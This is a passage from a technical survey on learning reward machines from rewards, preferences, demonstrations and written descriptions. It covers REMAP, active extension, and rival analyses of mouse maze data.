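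In the table for the coffee example, let x be the unknown reward for `o` and y the reward for `co`. The teacher prefers `co`, so y > x. Every other sequence in the table is as good as one of these two. REMAP replaces unknowns that must be equal with a single symbol (called unification), so only x and y remain. The rows now have the same pattern as before, with x in place of 0 and y in place of 1. The learner can read the nodes and transitions from this pattern without knowing any reward values.

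A constraint solver then chooses the numbers. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, y > x implies x = 0 and y = 1. If 0.5 is also possible, three assignments fit and the learner proposes one. A wrong choice leads to a counterexample, and REMAP requires the teacher to supply the correct reward with it.

REMAP sorts the sequences to avoid comparing every pair. In experiments, a table with N different sequences took about 0.2114 · N ln N preference queries. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 comparisons, while L* would need 1,000 rewards. If the teacher can check whole machines, REMAP always returns the minimal one after at most n + r − 1 of these checks, called equivalence queries. Here r is the number of possible rewards, and n is the number of nodes in a machine that attaches rewards to nodes instead of transitions. REMAP converts that machine to a reward machine at the end.

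If nobody can check a whole machine, the teacher can test it on random label sequences. To ensure with probability 1 − d that the kth proposed machine, if it passes, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of such sequences, the teacher must run (ln(1/d) + k ln 2)/ε tests. For ε = 0.01 and d = 0.05, this means 369 tests for the first machine and 647 for the fifth. The guarantee can be weak when rewards are rare. With five equally likely labels, only one in 625 random sequences of four labels visits four locations in the required order, so a machine that never gives a reward could easily pass.

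Hsiung and colleagues ran REMAP 100 times on each of 14 office and crafting tasks. It was always correct with exact equivalence queries, and with random tests it came closer to always being correct as the number of tests grew. But the teacher was a program that knew the true rewards and never made a mistake. The teacher also compared only the reward for the last label in each sequence, so it ranked delivering coffee and then stepping away (`con`) no higher than taking a single empty step (`n`). Most people would prefer the run with the delivery, so human teachers would need careful instructions to compare only the last reward. Hsiung and colleagues leave handling inconsistent answers to future work.

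### Choosing which histories to examine

When the learner has only an expert's behaviour, it can choose the histories after which to observe the expert. Shehab and colleagues developed a method for this, called active extension, for the case where the labels are also unknown. It works as follows:

1. Examine every history up to a small depth and find machines that fit.
2. Draw a random sample of these machines.
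3. For each sampled machine, search for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same environment state and at the same node of that machine.
4. Count how many sampled machines send both histories to the same node and how many separate them. The smaller number is the pair's score.
5. Check the expert's behaviour after the highest-scoring pairs. If it differs in some state, add the pair as a negative example.
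6. Refit the machines and repeat with longer histories, until the only machines left are renamings of one another.

The coffee task can illustrate the scoring if the labels are known. As described earlier, 16 two-node transition structures send n and ncn to different nodes. Every history in the table ends in cell (4,6).

| Pair of histories | Same node | Different nodes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
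| n and nnn | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| ncnnonn and ncncnnonn | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| n and ncncn | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| ncn and ncncn | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The expert acts differently after n and ncncn because it has coffee after ncncn but not after n, so this pair eliminates eight of the 16 machines. The pair ncn and ncncn has the same score, but the expert has coffee after both and acts identically, so all 16 machines remain. The score measures how much a query could reveal, so even a high-scoring query may eliminate no machines.

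Shehab and colleagues tested the method on the earlier warehouse task, which they call pick-and-drop. At depth 3, more than 150,000 solutions fitted, and they kept 10,000. The algorithm then checked up to 250 pairs at each depth. All 15 trials converged to the correct machine by depth 12 with 100 sampled machines, and by depth 18 with 50. Choosing pairs at random produced no useful constraints even by depth 20.

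The patrol task started with 1,152 solutions at depth 6. With 200 sampled machines, 96.6% of 30 trials converged by depth 13, compared with 83.3% with 100 sampled machines. Random choice left an average of 378 solutions. The next table compares active extension with examining every history.

| Patrol task | Every history, to depth 9 | Active extension, to depth 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
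| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find them | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| SAT solving time | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |

Active extension cut memory by a factor of about 170 but only halved total time. Almost all of its solving time, 2,350 seconds, went into the initial fit at depth 6.

In these experiments, the algorithm could look up the expert's exact action probabilities after any history. With a real expert, somebody would have to recreate each history and observe the next action many times. Under the confidence test described earlier, even strong preferences like those in the coffee example take 20 observations after each history, so checking 250 pairs would take 10,000 observations at every depth. The method can also miss a useful query, because a pair scores 0 if all the sampled machines are wrong about it in the same way.

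### Which kind of question to ask

The six coffee traces described earlier left two reward machines, which differ only in whether every reward requires fresh coffee. Any of these questions would separate them:

- What rewards does `coo` earn? The last one is 0 if the agent needs fresh coffee and 1 otherwise.
- Is `coo` better than `o`, judged by the last reward? They are equal if the agent needs fresh coffee.
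- Where does the expert go from (4,6) after a delivery? It heads for the coffee machine if it needs fresh coffee, and for the office otherwise.

Demonstrations can't separate policy-equivalent machines in the environment where they are equivalent, but demonstrations in a changed environment may. In the building where the only corridor to the office passes the coffee machine, the designer could open a second entrance to the office and start the expert beside it. The expert would walk straight in under a one-node machine that rewards every office visit, but would get coffee first under the correct machine. More generally, the designer can work out the best behaviour under each remaining machine in several possible layouts, then choose a layout where those behaviours split the machines evenly.

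The expert must understand the new layout and have time to adapt to it. Otherwise, a courier who keeps using the old corridor out of habit would seem to need coffee even if the task didn't require it. The change must also leave the task unchanged.

| Request | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a chosen sequence | A teacher who knows the rewards, or an environment that the agent can reset | Long sequences may take many attempts |
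| Preference between two sequences | A consistent judge and a list of possible rewards | Comparisons alone may not determine the numbers |
| Demonstration after a chosen history | A way to recreate the history and observe the expert repeatedly | Identical behaviour rules nothing out |
| Behaviour in a redesigned environment | A layout the designer can change and an expert who adapts to it | Physical changes are expensive, and habits can mislead |

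Recorded rewards are usually the best choice when they are available, since they can separate machines that lead to the same behaviour. Preferences suit cases where a person can judge outcomes but can't put numbers on them. Demonstrations suit cases where the expert's knowledge shows only in what they do. A redesign is worth the effort mainly when the remaining machines are equivalent in the current environment but differ in the one where the agent will work.

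### When to stop

Active extension stops when all the remaining machines are renamings of one another. On the patrol task, this happens when 36 machines remain. On the stack-avoid task with four nodes, it would never happen, because more than 1,000 machines remain at any depth, so further queries about that behaviour would not help.

A looser rule is to stop when the remaining machines are policy-equivalent. To test two machines, a practitioner can fit rewards to each, compute their optimal policies and run both machines in parallel through the environment. The machines are equivalent if their policies give the same action probabilities at every reachable combination of an environment state and one node from each machine. The patrol grid has at most 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations to check. Shehab and colleagues suggest adding an equivalence test to their algorithm but haven't yet done so.

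This rule is too loose if the environment or discount factor will change, as in the walkway and stack-avoid examples, or if the designer needs the machine to check whether a run succeeded.

Other methods stop when performance reaches a threshold. Memarian and colleagues set a minimum success rate, while Rens and colleagues ask a domain expert for an average reward that the agent should be able to achieve. If the best policy under the proposed machine would earn less than this, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Otherwise the agent follows that policy, which either earns what the machine predicts or produces a counterexample. Rens and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually propose a machine whose best policy reaches the expert's figure, provided it is no higher than the true optimum.

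If the expert's figure is too low, the agent can settle for less reward than is available. Suppose the office task gives a reward of 1 for one or two cups and 5 for three. In the first observation table, c and cc have identical rows, so L* proposes the ordinary two-node coffee machine. If the expert's figure is what single-cup deliveries earn, the agent will keep delivering one cup at a time. Every reward will match the machine's prediction, so the agent will never learn about the larger reward.

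## Inferring what a person wants from history-dependent behaviour

To help someone rather than just predict them, a robot needs to know why their behaviour depends on the past. A reward machine fitted to behaviour describes an intention only if its nodes track progress towards something the person wants and its rewards explain the person's choices as ways of getting that thing. It should also keep predicting those choices when circumstances change. The search for negative examples finds histories after which the person acts differently, whatever the reason, so it doesn't check any of these conditions.

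### Four reasons to act differently

Suppose a courier turned left at a junction earlier today and now turns right there. The courier's goal may have stages, with the left turn leading to coffee and the right turn to the delivery address. If so, the courier should start turning right after getting the coffee, however early or late that happens, and turn left again when the next delivery begins. Handing the courier a cup of coffee at the start would test this directly, because they should then skip the coffee machine.

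Alternatively, the courier may have learned something, such as that the left corridor is blocked, without changing what they want. This kind of change usually happens once and carries over into later deliveries. Telling the courier about the blockage in advance should remove the difference.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) studied thirsty mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The experimenters swapped the spouts once a mouse was choosing well. The method divided the behaviour into three "intentions", called exploitation, disengaged and exploration, in which the mice chose correctly 86%, 64% and 56% of the time. These are better described as strategies for one goal, because a mouse that tries the other spout after a dry one still wants water.

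The goal may also change, perhaps because the courier is tired and wants to go home. To detect this, the designer can compare couriers with the same record of events but different amounts of rest. The comparison is harder when the events themselves cause the change. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, simulated an agent that gets frustrated. Each time it meets a barrier, it gives up its goal with a probability of 15% times the number of barriers met so far, up to 90%. The chance that it still has its original goal is 85% after one barrier, 60% after two and 33% after three. With enough data, a search for negative examples would put these three histories at different nodes, even though the agent has only two goals.

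The moves within single runs can reveal such a hidden switch. After the same three barriers, some agents keep heading for the goal and others keep heading back, so each agent's successive moves are more consistent than they would be if every move were drawn independently from the average probabilities.

Finally, the courier may be following a habit or may have forgotten something. Psychologists test for habits by making the outcome worthless. If the courier knows that the office now has its own coffee machine, they will stop fetching coffee if they care about the office having it, but will carry on for a while if they are acting from habit. A courier who has forgotten that they collected the coffee acts as if they never had. Forgetting should happen more often after long delays or interruptions, and a reminder should correct it.

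### Mice in a maze

The main test of reward machine inference on real behaviour uses mice. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let ten thirsty mice roam a dark maze for seven hours. The maze is a tree of 127 places that branches in two at each of six levels, with the entrance to the mouse's home at the root. A water port at one end point gives water at most once every 90 seconds.

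Shehab and colleagues applied their method to 200 trajectories of 22 steps each. At every step, a mouse could stay, go left, go right or reverse. They labelled the water port w, the entrance h and the other 125 places i, and allowed the reward machine at most two nodes. The algorithm found a unique machine, in which the mouse seeks water at the first node and explores or goes home after reaching the port.

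The uniqueness is less informative than it sounds. With two nodes and three labels, only 27 transition structures are non-stuttering, as in the coffee task, and two comparisons are enough to single out one. If the mice act differently at some ordinary place before and after visiting the port (the histories h, i and h, i, w, i), three structures remain. If they also act differently at the entrance when setting out and when returning from the port (h and h, i, w, i, h), only one remains, which moves to its second node at the port and stays there.

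The result therefore supports the claim that mice behave differently after reaching the water. It doesn't show that two nodes are the right number, because Shehab and colleagues set that limit themselves. With three nodes, the algorithm found that more than one of the 1,000 non-stuttering structures fitted.

The rewards also explain the behaviour poorly. The mice never visited most of the places, and about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero. The method takes the logarithm of each probability, so Shehab and colleagues raised them all to at least 0.05. The policy implied by their machine then differed from the mice's by 2.66, about 10% less than the 2.97 for a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. The three-node machine they show did slightly worse, at 2.71.

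The trajectories are also too short to show the whole cycle. Each trajectory covers 22 one-second steps, and no mouse could drink, wait for the port to refill and drink again in that time. The data therefore don't include whatever makes a mouse thirsty again. The machine never returns to its water-seeking state, even though each mouse made more than a hundred trips into the maze that night.

### Rival accounts of the same trajectories

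The 200 trajectories come from earlier work by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022). They explain the behaviour by rewards that drift over time. In their model, the reward for place s at time t is

r(s, t) = α₁(t) · m₁(s) + α₂(t) · m₂(s),

where m₁ and m₂ are fixed maps of how rewarding each place is, and the weights α₁ and α₂ change gradually. The inferred maps have high rewards at the water port and the entrance. The water weight starts high and falls, and the entrance becomes the more rewarding place after about six seconds. Ashwood and colleagues interpret this as thirst giving way to satiation and fatigue.

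A mouse that heads straight for the port reaches the water in six moves, at about the time the drift reaches its turning point. The choice of trajectories makes time and events even harder to separate. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to pick trajectories with similar routes and timing, which kept fewer than a fifth of the trips. The selection also left out roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse, when most of the learning took place. This suited their study, which wasn't about learning, but it means the data can't show how much the animals' behaviour depended on what the mice had found out.

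Zhu and colleagues analysed the same 200 trajectories as switches between separate intentions. At each step, the mouse keeps or changes its current intention with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on its location. Using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, they chose a model with two intentions, which they call "thirsty" and "tired". It predicted held-out trajectories better than the model with drifting rewards did. They take this as evidence that intentions change in steps, but the two models also use different methods to infer rewards. In a simulated test, their method did better even with a single intention, so the gain does not come only from the switching.

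Longer recordings give better evidence about what triggers the change. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) returned to the raw data and cut it into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. A model with three modes, for seeking water, going home and exploring, fitted best. Prediction improved when the chance of switching could depend on the mouse's location, and again when the reward could depend on the previous location too. For example, a mouse at the port in explore mode gets a higher inferred reward for leaving (1.0) than for staying (0.4), which makes sense because the port gives no water for the next 90 seconds.

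The accounts make different predictions about a mouse that gets lost and needs 15 steps to find the water:

| Account | What changes the mouse's behaviour | The lost mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Shehab and colleagues | Reaching the port | Keeps seeking water until it arrives |
| Ashwood and colleagues | Time since the trip began | Is drawn home more than to the water after about six seconds |
| Zhu and colleagues | Chance, at a fixed rate | May turn back at any step |
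| Ke and colleagues | Chance, at a rate that depends on location | Is more likely to change at some places than at others |

The improvement that Ke and colleagues found suggests that location matters, as it would if the mice's goal had stages. But time seems to matter too. Ashwood and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both found that a second group of mice, which were not thirsty and had no water port, explored at first and then became increasingly inclined to go home. Drinking did not cause this change, so fatigue or waning curiosity may also be part of why thirsty mice go home.

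Any visit to the port within 90 seconds of a drink is dry, so comparing behaviour after wet and dry visits would show whether drinking matters or only reaching the port. Giving a mouse water before it enters would test for habit, since a habitual mouse would run to the port anyway. Blocking the port for different lengths of time would separate the effect of elapsed time from the effect of reaching the water.

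Sheng and colleagues recently fitted a recurrent neural network to the long recordings to learn how the mouse's history affects its intentions. They again used three intentions, and reported a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' method. This comparison may overstate the network's advantage, because the network's inputs at each step include the action the mouse takes at that step.

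They also applied the method to recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. With four intentions, it divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. An operator moving a cup goes through most of these in a single task, so what the model labels a change of intention could equally be a move to the next stage of one goal. We can't tell from the predictions alone which description is right.

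### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

People also make mistakes, and a method that assumes every demonstration succeeds will infer a task that allows those mistakes. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2018) address this in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. They look for a specification, a rule that each whole run either satisfies or breaks, and favour rules that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random behaviour would.

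Suppose a share p of N demonstrations satisfies a rule, and random actions would satisfy it with probability q. If p is greater than q, the rule's score is

N · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

Each extra point makes the rule e ≈ 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, if all were equally likely beforehand. Here are invented figures for ten coffee runs, one of which failed:

| Rule | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random runs that satisfy it | Score |
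|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the office | 100% | 50% | 6.9 |
| Fetch coffee, then reach the office | 90% | 5% | 23.8 |
| Fetch coffee, pass the mail room, then reach the office | 90% | 1% | 38.2 |

The coffee rule scores much higher than the office rule, even though one demonstration breaks the coffee rule. Some rules imply others, and the algorithm uses this to search a large set of rules. Among rules that the same demonstrations satisfy, the strictest has the lowest q and therefore the highest score, so the search can skip many of the others.

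The last row shows what goes wrong if the courier passes the mail room out of habit. The score counts the habit as part of the task, because random behaviour would rarely reproduce it. A prior that favours simple rules can counteract this, but the score alone does not distinguish habits from requirements.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2020) refined the likelihood in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* by modelling an expert who can react to chance events but can't foresee them. A deliberate step towards lava is then much stronger evidence of what the expert wanted than being pushed into it by a gust of wind. The method scores each action by how much it improves the chance of satisfying the rule from that point on.

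Computing this likelihood requires tracking the whole history, and four actions allow about a trillion sequences of length 20. The method stores the possible histories as a binary decision diagram, a compressed graph that merges histories with the same future. This makes the running time grow polynomially with the length of the run instead of exponentially. On the recharging task described earlier, the complete rule scored higher than rules containing only part of it. The later algorithm that learned the drying rule from two demonstrations builds on this likelihood.

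### Asking people to judge whole runs

A person's judgement of a run can reveal what they want without involving their own habits. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) learn from one rating for each whole run. They train a recurrent neural network to predict a reward for each step, so that the rewards add up to the rating. In one of their tasks, reaching a treasure counts only if the agent has already picked up a key, so the network must learn to remember whether the agent has picked up the key.

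Their models recovered the step-by-step rewards accurately and were good enough to train agents. However, the ratings came from a program that applied a known reward function. People are less consistent and may give too much weight to how a run ends.

The more recent *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours. The reward can depend on earlier steps, and the model learns a weight for each step, since people may base a choice on a few critical moments. Agents trained with it solved control tasks on which earlier methods failed. This suggests that memory helps to model human judgements, although the model also differs from those methods in other ways.

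Both methods store the memory in a neural network, which makes it hard to inspect. A designer could use the predicted rewards as reward traces and fit a reward machine to them, allowing for noise. The preference queries described earlier produce a machine directly, but they require a judge who answers consistently.

### Starting from a description

People can often say what they want directly. *RM-VLM* turns a written task into a reward machine and uses images to follow the agent's progress through it. A language model first lists the events that the task mentions, then writes a small machine for each part of the task, and a program combines these machines. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, labels each recorded image with the events it shows. A smaller network learns to produce the same labels faster.

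Because the labels may be wrong, the method keeps a probability for each node, as Parac and colleagues do. It also uses knowledge of what is physically possible. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of an open drawer can't move the machine straight to success.

*RM-VLM* includes 12 tasks, set in a simple grid, a simulated robot scene and a 3D room. With ten attempts per task, 114 of the 120 generated machines were equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed, for instance because one label led to two different nodes. Splitting the task into parts was important, because when the model had to write the whole machine at once, it failed every time on three robot tasks that allow steps in more than one order.

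The experiments on learning to act used the expert-written machines, so they test the images and not the whole chain from sentence to behaviour. In the grid, success rates were between 95% and 100%. In the 3D room, they ranged from 56% to 93%. The robot tasks show what labelling errors cost:

| Robot task | Best method without a reward machine | Labels taken as correct | Probabilities over nodes | True labels |
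|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 73% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 10% | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 6% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 2% | 53% | 73% | 72% |

The vision-language model correctly judged whether the window was open in only 59% of images. The window was open in 36% of them, so always answering "not open" would have been right 64% of the time. Tracking probabilities compensated for the model's errors on most tasks, but not on the closing and locking task, which requires recognising a closed drawer and window. The method also needs an estimate of how often each label is wrong, which requires some correctly labelled images.

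A description can provide information that behaviour does not. The instruction "never pick up a box" covers a situation that a careful demonstrator never gets into. "Open both the drawer and the window" allows either order, even if the speaker always opens the drawer first. A description can also distinguish success from failure after the task ends, which behaviour could not do in the stack-avoid task.

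It also brings new errors. People leave out what seems obvious, such as not spilling the coffee, and a model may misread an ambiguous sentence or look for the wrong thing in the image. The 114 matches show that the model usually agreed with an expert about what a clear sentence means, but not that the sentence captured everything the speaker wanted. Behaviour is a useful check. If the description doesn't mention the mail room but the courier never skips it, the designer should ask whether the visit matters.

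### Keeping several machines

A practitioner can therefore use each source to propose or eliminate candidate machines, and keep every plausible one that fits. The set should include the machine that the written description implies, and some machines with an extra node, since the smallest may be missing memory that the task needs. It should also include explanations without a staged goal, such as fatigue or a blocked corridor, if the data allow them.

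The next step is to show the person short histories on which the candidate machines differ. If one machine requires coffee, another mail and a third both, the designer can ask whether the courier's job would be done after delivering only the coffee, and then after delivering only the mail. These questions are easier to answer than questions about a diagram of nodes and transitions. It also helps to ask people why they act as they do, because "I always go that way" and "they need their mail" support different machines. People sometimes invent reasons after the fact, so it is best to check important answers against what they do when circumstances change.

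Until it gets answers, the robot can act in a way that every candidate machine rewards. If fetching the mail adds four steps and γ = 0.99, bringing both items is worth about 96% as much as bringing only the right one, whichever machine is correct. Bringing coffee alone is worth nothing if the office wanted mail. Doing both is safe only if the extra action is harmless. If the mail might be private, touching it would be forbidden under some candidates, so the robot should ask or wait.

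### Goals that no machine fits

People may not have a fixed goal with a finite number of stages. Thirst and tiredness build up gradually, and people change their minds while they act. Some of the evidence above supports this. Ke and colleagues predicted the mice's behaviour better when they let the reward depend on the last three or four locations instead of the last two. In the recordings of people operating a robot arm, Sheng and colleagues found that the fit kept improving up to six intentions, the most they tried. They showed the results for four because with more, the segments became too short to interpret. If the number of nodes depends on where the analyst stops, a small machine may reflect that choice more than it reflects the person.

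A helper needs to distinguish only the histories that call for different help, so it doesn't need a complete model of someone's mind. Thirst is a matter of degree, but a robot deciding whether to bring water may need only two or three levels. More accurate prediction also doesn't always change the interpretation. Ke and colleagues found that the modes they inferred from longer histories were very close to those they inferred from only the last two locations.

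This reply is convincing for a task like delivering coffee, which has a clear end and which the person can describe. It is weaker when people are still working out what they want, or when the question influences the answer. In those cases, there may be no true machine to find, however much data is collected. The designer can still use a reward machine as a written agreement about what the robot should do for now, as long as the person can read and change it.
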